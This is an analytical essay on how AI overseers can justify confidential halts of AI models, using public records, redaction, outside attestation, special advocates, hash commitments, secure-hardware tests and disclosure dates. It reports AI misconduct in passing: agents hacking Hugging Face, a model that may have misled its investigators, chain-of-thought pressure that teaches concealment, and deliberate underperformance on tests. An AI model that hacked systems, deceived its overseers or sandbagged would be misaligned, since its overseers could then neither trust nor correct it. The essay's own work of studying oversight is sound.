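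The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people in Chicago judged the legitimacy of the police and courts largely by whether their procedures were fair. For *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990), interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in 1984 and asked how they saw the police and courts, what experience they had had with them in the past year, and whether they obeyed the law. A year later the interviewers spoke again to 804 of them, chosen at random, so Tyler could compare changes in a person's attitudes with changes in that person's behaviour, as well as compare different people at one time. People who thought the authorities legitimate were more likely to obey the law. They cared less about winning than about having honest, neutral officials who listened to them and treated them with respect.

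An overseer can do most of this without disclosing its evidence. It can hear the developer before deciding, apply the same rule to every company and answer letters politely. OpenAI's old board did not give Sam Altman a chance to respond, and Tyler's findings suggest that this would have reduced its support among the staff even if it had been right about him. Neutrality is harder to demonstrate, because an outsider who cannot compare the evidence in two cases cannot tell whether the overseer treated them alike.

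The study is also weaker support for closed halts than it looks. People reported their own behaviour, and the second round of interviews cannot show which change came first, since someone who starts breaking the law may then lose respect for the police. A driver who gets a speeding ticket knows roughly how fast he was going, whereas the customers of a halted AI company know nothing about the tests. Tyler measured whether people feel that an authority is legitimate, so a courteous overseer might score well even with a 20% false-halt rate.

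### Can unseen reasons bind anyone?

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that any of these procedures can replace the evidence. His paper *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) gives the example of a US attorney general who defended a warrantless wiretapping programme by saying that it had helped to protect the country from terrorist attacks but was too secret for him to give examples. Citizens could not test the claim, but they could not simply ignore it either, because they had allowed the government to keep secrets on the assumption that some information is too dangerous to publish. The philosopher Christopher Kutz objects that people cannot consent to what the government hides from them, so secret policies undermine its right to rule. Applied to halts, the objection is that people have no reason to obey a halt if they may not see the reason for it, and that an official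 who never has to show evidence will eventually halt something for a bad reason.

The best reply to the first half of the objection is that authority often binds people without persuading them. Drivers keep to the side of the road that the law requires, even if they would have chosen the other. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), an essay by the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska, argues that citizens authorise a government to decide within certain limits, and need not know or approve each decision. If they can be bound by a decision they think mistaken, they can be bound by one whose details they haven't seen. The argument covers only shallow secrets. It also requires that the government stay within the agreed limits and that there be some way to check that it does.

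That reply protects an overseer who follows a rule people could examine beforehand, but it does much less for one who improvises in an emergency. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska argues that necessity alone cannot give secret measures authority. If an unforeseen threat justifies lowering the threshold for secrecy once, the next threat can justify lowering it again, until no limit is left. At best, an emergency measure earns what the philosopher David Owen calls vindication, meaning that people have no reason to regret it in hindsight. The order against Fable 5 was a halt of this kind, since no published rule specified what sort of bypass would trigger one. It also applied to foreign users worldwide, who had never authorised the US government to make decisions for them.

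One practical answer to the second half of the objection, about abuse, is to keep halts temporary. The World Health Organization's pause of its hydroxychloroquine trial lasted 11 days, which is short enough that people will accept a lot on trust. But temporary halts can drag on. In December 2025 the US Interior Department suspended five offshore wind farms under construction, citing a classified report on national security. It planned a 90-day review, which it could extend. News From The States' *Specific Revolution Wind national security risks remain classified* reports that an official told a court the agency did not know whether anything could reduce the risks. A time limit protects the developer only if the overseer must make its case again to stop the halt from ending automatically.

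Another answer is to let someone else, such as a judge, see the evidence. One of the five wind farms, Revolution Wind, had installed 58 of its 65 turbines, according to National Law Review. The government had not given the developers the classified report and had blacked out nearly all of its eight-page public filing. But Judge Royce Lamberth read the report and, on January 12, 2026, let construction resume. E&E News' *Revolution Wind beats Trump in court, raising hope for other frozen projects* reports that Lamberth noted the department had taken a month to act on the military's findings, a delay that suggested the threat was less grave than the department claimed. He also found that the department had not properly explained its change of position.

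Lamberth said the security argument "may be pretextual", according to The New Bedford Light's *Federal judge allows Revolution Wind to resume construction off R.I. coast*, and pointed out that the interior secretary had recently criticised offshore wind for unrelated reasons. The department's own announcement, quoted by S&P Global, cited national security and in the same sentence called the projects "expensive, unreliable". By late January four of the five projects had won permission to restart, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Revives Martha’s Vineyard Wind Project Halted by Trump* (2026), and the National Wildlife Federation lists all five as free to resume.

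A slow response, a poor explanation and a hostile secretary were enough to make anyone suspicious, even without expertise in military radar. But an outsider who knew only these facts would still have had to wonder whether the secret report contained something alarming enough to outweigh them. Judge Lamberth could rule that out because he had read the report.

Sagar has good reasons to think that most reviewers do worse. The executive controls what they see, and most members of the Senate's intelligence committee learned of the wiretapping programme only after the news media revealed it. Reviewers may also protect their own party's government or unfairly attack an opposing party's. American judges usually defer to the government when it predicts harm to national security. Sagar concludes that, because nobody can watch the reviewers at work, citizens have no rational basis for trusting them.

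That conclusion is too strong, because outsiders can see how often reviewers overturn halts. The careless overseer described earlier made 45 correct halts and 190 false ones, so each halt had a 19% chance of being right before review. If a deferential reviewer upholds every correct halt and 95% of the false ones, the chance for an upheld halt is only 20%. If a strict reviewer upholds 95% of the correct halts and 20% of the false ones, it is 53%. A reviewer who has recently overturned a halt is therefore more believable when upholding the next one. Mokrosinska mentions ways to make reviewers stricter, such as giving opposition parties seats on the committee, as Germany does, or sending doubtful cases to a second panel.

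The remaining option is to release the evidence later. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that the harms of publicity eventually end, while its benefits do not. He admitted that in defence and foreign affairs nobody could say when the harms would end. Sagar adds that the officials who decide when to release documents may be the people those documents would embarrass, or allies of those people. Shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, including material on the Iran-Contra scandal, President George W. Bush signed an order allowing a sitting president to withhold earlier presidents' papers.

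If a halt is based on a temporary flaw in a model's safeguards, the overseer can justify it by disclosing the evidence later, and a date fixed in advance would make that disclosure harder to evade. The disclosure comes too late to help the company that lost money, but it lets everyone else judge how far to trust the overseer's next halt. When the evidence is a recipe for a pathogen, it can't be disclosed later either. Outsiders will then have to depend on reviewers permanently, so it matters much more that the overseer does not choose those reviewers.

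### The cost of waiting for proof

Outsiders can avoid trusting anyone by insisting on a review before every halt, which is wise if waiting is likely to do less damage on average than halting. Suppose a halt costs a developer and its customers $10 million a day, a dangerous system would do $100 million of damage a day, and a review takes ten days. Suppose also that the careless overseer ordered the halt, so there is only a 19% chance that the system is dangerous. Leaving it running during the review would do about $190 million of damage on average, while halting it would cost $100 million. It is therefore reasonable to accept the halt until the review is finished, even though it is probably a mistake.

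If the strict reviewer rejects the halt, the chance of danger falls to about 1.5% and the expected damage from running the system falls to $1.5 million a day. That is less than the $10 million a day the halt costs, so the system should go back into use. If the reviewer upholds the halt, the expected damage is $53 million a day and the halt should continue. Without a review, the chance of danger stays at 19%, and on these figures the halt would continue indefinitely. An overseer that can get outsiders to accept a halt on weak evidence therefore has little reason to look for better evidence unless a deadline forces it to.

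The calculation also depends heavily on the damage estimate, which may come from the overseer and also be secret. Had the estimate been $30 million a day instead of $100 million, waiting for the review would have been cheaper. An overseer that claims the damage could run to trillions can justify halting almost anything, however unlikely the danger. Outsiders should therefore want to know at least what kind of harm the overseer fears and how soon it could happen. A model that could help someone release a pathogen next week is a good reason to halt before the review, but a risk that the government itself took a month to act on is not.

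## What can an overseer show in place of the evidence?

An overseer that has to keep its evidence confidential can still tell outsiders when it acted, under what rule, and who else has read the evidence. It can also prove later that nobody has altered the evidence since then. These substitutes are weaker than the evidence itself, but a few of them together can answer most of a reasonable outsider's questions.

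### A public record of the decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to write a record of every important decision before acting on it. The record names the people who supplied the evidence, those who challenged the decision, and the person who made it. It also states whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and somebody adds the outcome later. An independent supervisor reads the full record. The public gets a summary that names the person who decided and states whether anyone objected, whether that person overrode a warning, and what happened. The supervisor keeps the objectors' names confidential so that junior staff can object safely. Anyone who withholds part of the record has to give a reason and a time limit. Even a military programme would have to disclose that the record exists, though it could keep the contents secret.

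The record is designed mainly for decisions to go ahead, such as a release, but it suits a halt just as well if the overseer adds the rule it applied. In the case of Fable 5, the record would have shown on the first day what Congress learned in July, that no other department had reviewed the Commerce Department's order.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, already does something similar. In July 2025 it said it would announce each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the company responsible. The announcement includes the product, the company, the date of the report and the 90-day deadline for a fix, but no technical details. Users can then see that a problem exists and how long the company has left to fix it. A real drawback is that attackers also learn which product to examine, though this matters little for products they already examine constantly.

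A record proves that an identifiable person made a decision on a certain date and can be asked about it, but not that the evidence was good. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the name is "decoration" if the record can have no consequences, so they want a serious failure to trigger a public review. Reviewers would check whether the person had stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, not whether the decision had turned out well. People judged by outcomes choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An overseer judged that way would usually halt too much, because nobody finds out whether a halted system would have been safe.

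The overseer should publish a record of every review, including those that ended with no action. If it published records only when it was worried, each record would alert people to a possible problem, as an unscheduled meeting of a trial's monitoring committee does.

### Redaction with reasons

California's SB 53 lets AI developers redact the safety documents it requires them to publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. As far as the need for secrecy allows, developers must describe what kind of information they removed and justify removing it. They must also keep the full text for five years.

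The duty to keep the full text is the most useful part, because a court or regulator can later compare it with the redacted version. A developer that knows this has less reason to black out a failed test and call it a trade secret. But the law does not require anyone to check redactions routinely or to publish the full text when the five years are up. Some secrets also last much longer than five years. The law binds developers, so it does not stop a government from halting a model and releasing only a heavily redacted explanation.

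Anthropic's 2025 report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work marked where text had been redacted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the public version with the full one. The missing passages were short and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that the redactions fit the company's two stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information.

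One set of redactions did matter to METR's conclusions. It covered how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR asked for a summary of the redacted material. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, and added some details about the two Opus models. An overseer could do the same by replacing each passage it removes with a sentence on what the passage contributes to the argument, so that readers can tell which redactions matter.

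Without METR, though, the public could not have known whether the redactions hid trade secrets or bad news. Redactions show where text is missing and how much, but outsiders need someone who has read the full text to tell them what kind of information was removed.

### An outside reader

METR has read nonpublic evidence at several AI companies and published attestations about it. Each attestation concerned a company's claims or an incident rather than a halt, but together they show what an outside reviewer can learn and what can obstruct the review.

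For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the full report, an internal critique of it and written answers to questions. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model penalised for expressing bad intentions may learn to stop expressing them. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. Only METR had seen this answer, so no member of the public could have questioned it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

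METR could not directly verify the estimate of computing power, and it had interviewed only one employee to see whether staff agreed with the company's answers. It also could not publish those answers.

A second case shows how an attestation can correct a public claim. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five of them first gave answers that suggested more risk. Anthropic followed up with them and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reveals that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the claim was inaccurate. METR also objected that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have chosen that answer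 while believing the chance was 40%.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's months in public use. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. A reviewer attesting to a halt should likewise say separately whether the halt was right and whether the overseer's evidence supported it. A reviewer who says only that the halt was right may have reached that view for other reasons, even if the overseer's evidence is weak.

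Control over publication matters as much as access. Anthropic could have stopped the second review from being published at all. If a company blocks every unfavourable review, the public sees only favourable ones and learns little from them. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR announce from the start that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published.

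METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company could veto the report, but each could remove its own non-public information or leave silently partway through. METR writes that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It acknowledges that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

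The most demanding case came after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in detail.

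| Review | What METR could see | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | The full report, an internal critique, written answers and one employee interview | Anthropic checked METR's text before publication and changed nothing |
| Anthropic's report on automated research, 2026 | Unpublished documents, including the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups | Anthropic could redact or veto the review and did neither |
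| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models and private information about their use | Each company could redact its own information or withdraw silently |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | About 1,300 records of agents' work, and conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI set the questions and dates and could redact non-public information |

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and for the third visit they received 1,196 records, some of which they already had. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random from those the agents had exchanged and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages. A sample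 of 100 is enough for a strong check, because if a tenth of the messages had come from missing agents, the sample would include none of those messages only about once in 38,000 tries. Anyone who reads a closed file can use this method to check whether the overseer has left out inconvenient parts. The method requires a complete list to sample from, and in this case OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

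Other limits were harder to overcome. OpenAI had shut down the main model involved, so the investigators could not run it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or a later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI allowed METR to examine the period from July 7 to 13. METR gives the period as June 26 to July 13, but almost everything it read dated from July 7 or later.

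There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. This weakens the attestation, although METR deserves credit for disclosing the problem.

OpenAI also limited direct quotations of its agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas METR's private report contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. On the first page of the public report, METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Any overseer that releases a redacted file could ask its outside reader for a similar statement, which would tell outsiders whether the redactions hid anything important.

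METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. It admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. Other reviewers who depend on invitations have the same reason to be lenient. When a halt is disputed, a court or legislature should therefore choose who reviews the evidence, because the overseer and the developer each want a particular answer.

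Outsiders also need to know how much whoever reviewed the evidence took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for this purpose. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors can rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a claim to have ruled out such deception deserves suspicion.

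Reviews can also take too long. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on October 20 and November 5, at least seven weeks after the report. A company whose main product is offline cannot wait that long. The OpenAI investigation took only four weeks from the first visit to publication, but a halt would need at least a preliminary opinion within days.

### Advocates and summaries in court

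Courts have dealt with secret evidence for much longer than AI evaluators have. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the government's secret evidence and argues against it on behalf of the person who is not allowed to see it. After reading it, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with that person.

The European Court of Human Rights examined this system in *A v United Kingdom* (2009), brought by eleven men whom Britain had detained without charge as suspected terrorists. The court accepted that a special advocate could partly make up for the secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. If the government says he attended a training camp at a certain place between certain dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. One of the men knew that the government was relying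 on large sums that had passed through his bank account, but he did not know what supposedly linked the money to terrorism, so he could not contest that link. The court found the procedure unfair to four of the men.

Four months later, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the same principle to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. It held that the suspect must learn the essence of the allegations, however strong the secret evidence is. The government then had to disclose more or give up the order, and in AF's case it gave up the order.

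The European Union had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, over alleged support for al-Qaeda. In *Kadi II* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that at least one of the stated reasons for the freeze needed a solid factual basis. If the authorities will not show their evidence even to the judges, the judges have to decide without it. Several of the reasons given to Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced evidence to support them, so he won.

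These cases suggest a practical test for a halt: whether the developer could reply to the summary. Anthropic could not reply usefully to a "national security threat". If the letter had said that a newly reported technique made Fable find a certain kind of software flaw, Anthropic could have tested other public models on the same task that weekend and told the government the results. Anthropic published such a comparison on June 30, after the halted models had been offline for more than two weeks.

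Special advocates are among the system's strongest critics. When the government proposed in 2011 to extend secret hearings to ordinary civil cases, most of them signed a response in which they called the procedure inherently unfair. They could seek a judge's permission to ask their client a question, but the government's lawyers would see the request and learn what the defence was thinking. They also had no practical way to call their own expert witnesses. Parliament still extended the procedure to civil cases in 2013.

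Both complaints would be more serious in an AI case. A lawyer who reads a transcript of a model attacking a test network is unlikely to know whether the attack is new or trivial. The developer's engineers could explain it best, but they are not allowed to see it. An advocate for a halted developer would therefore need outside engineers who are cleared to see the evidence. A summary can fail altogether if the allegation itself identifies the source. The advocate also speaks for the developer, so the public learns only that somebody has challenged the evidence and whether the judge was persuaded.

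### A fingerprint of the file

An overseer can prove that its evidence existed on the day of the halt without revealing any of it. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a document from its fingerprint or to find two documents that share one.

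Suppose an overseer rates the danger of AI models from 0 to 9 and gives one model a 7. It wants to keep the rating secret for now but prove later that it did not change the rating. It publishes the full SHA-256 fingerprint of the single character 7, which begins 7902699b. When it reveals the rating, anyone can run SHA-256 on 7 and get the same result. If the overseer falsely claimed that the rating had been 5, anyone could see that the fingerprint of 5, which begins ef2d127d, does not match the published one.

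This version has a serious flaw. An outsider does not have to wait, because there are only ten possible ratings. Running the function on each of them takes a fraction of a second, and one of the results will match. The overseer therefore has to add random padding before it computes the fingerprint:

fingerprint = SHA-256(random padding + document)

With 128 random bits of padding, an outsider who suspects that the rating is 7 would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ possible paddings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, to check. At a billion billion attempts per second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years. The overseer keeps the padding secret until it publishes the document, then publishes both together. Long documents also need padding if outsiders could guess most of the text, as with a standard form that has only a few blanks.

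Anthropic used fingerprints in April 2026 when it described the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. The model had found flaws that the software's makers had not yet fixed, and details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes, which serve as fingerprints, of some of its documents about these flaws and promised to release the documents once the makers had time to respond. Readers could then check the documents against the hashes to confirm that Anthropic had not written them later to support its claims.

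A fingerprint proves what a document contained by a certain date, but the document may still be wrong or invented. An overseer can also cheat by publishing several padded fingerprints, such as one for each of ten possible ratings, and later opening whichever looks best. It should therefore number its fingerprints and either open all of them or explain each one it leaves closed.

A fingerprint is useful even for a file that can never be made public, because a cleared reviewer can check the file against it. The Commerce Department could have published a fingerprint of its assessment of Fable on June 12. In July, an official told Congress that the government's testing body had analysed the danger. A member with access to the file could then have used the fingerprint to check whether that analysis existed when the order went out. An overseer can also fingerprint each part of a file separately,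 so that it can release the test questions years before the model's answers. All of this takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, so overseers have little excuse for not doing it.

### Tests that reveal only the result

A test could settle some disputes, but the developer will not hand over its model or the evaluator its questions. Certain processors can run the test in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor signs a certificate containing the test program's fingerprint, so people elsewhere can check which program is running.

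The developer and the evaluator first read the program carefully, to make sure it will reveal only a score, and agree on it. Each then sends its secret (the developer's model or the evaluator's questions) in encrypted form and releases the key only after checking the certificate. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and outputs the score. The public can see the score, but neither side sees the other's secret.

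The messaging service Signal announced a simple use of this technology in 2017. Its servers find which of a user's contacts also use Signal without letting the company read the address book. The app checks the certificate before it sends anything. Testing a large AI model is much more demanding, but Nvidia has included a similar feature in its AI chips since the H100, its leading chip of 2023.

A certificate shows that a particular program produced a particular score, but not that the questions were good or that the score reflects the model's full abilities. A model that deliberately underperforms on other tests would do so here too. Customers may also be using a different model from the one the evaluator tested, and checking this requires comparing the two models' fingerprints.

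The seal can also be broken. In October 2025 researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD processors, which would let an attacker forge certificates. The attacker has to open the server, which protects Signal's users from most criminals. This offers much less protection when a developer runs the test in its own data centre, because the developer can open the server, so the machine should be somewhere that neither side controls.

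Hardware also can't help with much of the evidence behind real halts, because no program can score a whistleblower's account of a meeting or the 52-page memo about Sam Altman that OpenAI's directors had read.

### A date for opening the file

Trials usually settle arguments about a halt by publishing the results. US law requires many trials to report their results on a public register within a year of the last measurement of their main outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in the Lancet in 2020 that 41% of the 4,209 trials due to report had done so on time, 23% had reported late, and the rest had not reported. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any by then.

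Project Zero's deadline is more effective because nobody has to enforce it. The team already has the details of the flaw, so the company cannot delay disclosure by doing nothing, as a trial's sponsor can. If the company has not fixed the flaw after 90 days, the team normally publishes the details anyway. If it has, users usually get another 30 days to install the fix before the team publishes.

An overseer could get the same effect by giving the file to a court or a national archive on the day of the halt, for publication on a set date. To delay publication, the overseer would have to persuade a judge that the danger remained. The date can also depend on an event, such as 30 days after the developer fixes a flaw. If the file contains instructions that will always be dangerous, the overseer can instead set a date for an outside reader to check whether it still has to stay closed.

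A disclosure date mainly affects the overseer, which has to decide knowing that others will read the file while its officials may still be in office. Outsiders gain nothing until that date.

### Which substitute suits which secret?

| Substitute | Secrets it suits best | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public record of the decision | Any, including intelligence | That the evidence supports the decision |
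| Redaction with reasons | Trade secrets | What the missing passages contain |
| Attestation by an outside reader | Dangerous instructions and trade secrets | The reader's skill and independence |
| Cleared advocate and a summary | Intelligence and whistleblowers' reports | That the advocate understood the evidence |
| Fingerprint of the file | Unfixed flaws, and test questions still in use | That the contents are true |
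| Test in secure hardware | Test questions and model weights | That the test measures the danger |
| Fixed date for disclosure | Fixable flaws and ageing trade secrets | Everything, until the date arrives |

Even when the file contains instructions for a biological weapon, an overseer can publish the record and a fingerprint of the file, and let an outside reader check the fingerprint against the file. For a flaw that the developer can fix in a month, a fingerprint and a date may be enough.

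### A model halt notice

A notice that uses several of these substitutes can fit on one page. It should also cover what Perez found missing from existing laws, including what the companies must preserve and when the system may restart. The overseer, company and model in this example are imaginary.

> **AI Safety Authority, Halt Notice 7, May 3.** At 3 p.m. today we ordered Northfield to end all outside access to its model Heron 3 by 7 p.m. The order also binds the two cloud companies that host copies. Northfield's staff may keep using the model to repair it. We acted under rule 4, published last year, which requires a halt when an ordinary user can get past a model's safeguards and obtain attack software that no other public model will write. Our testers did this yesterday, and we think criminals could do it within days. Our director, Ana Keller, made the decision. A senior colleague argued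 for a warning instead, and the director's written answer is in the file. This morning we told Northfield what the method does and which safeguard it defeats. Northfield disagrees that the danger is urgent. We are withholding the method until 30 days after Northfield blocks it, and the name of the person who reported it until that person agrees to its release. The padded SHA-256 fingerprint of our file is on our website. Two reviewers chosen by the legislature have the file. By May 10 they will publish their opinion of the decision and the evidence, and list what they could not check. Northfield and the cloud companies must keep all logs from April 1 onwards. Access may resume as soon as a new safeguard stops the method in at least 990 of 1,000 attempts by our testers. Even without that fix, the halt ends on May 17 unless we persuade the reviewers to extend it. Northfield can appeal to the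 federal court at any time.
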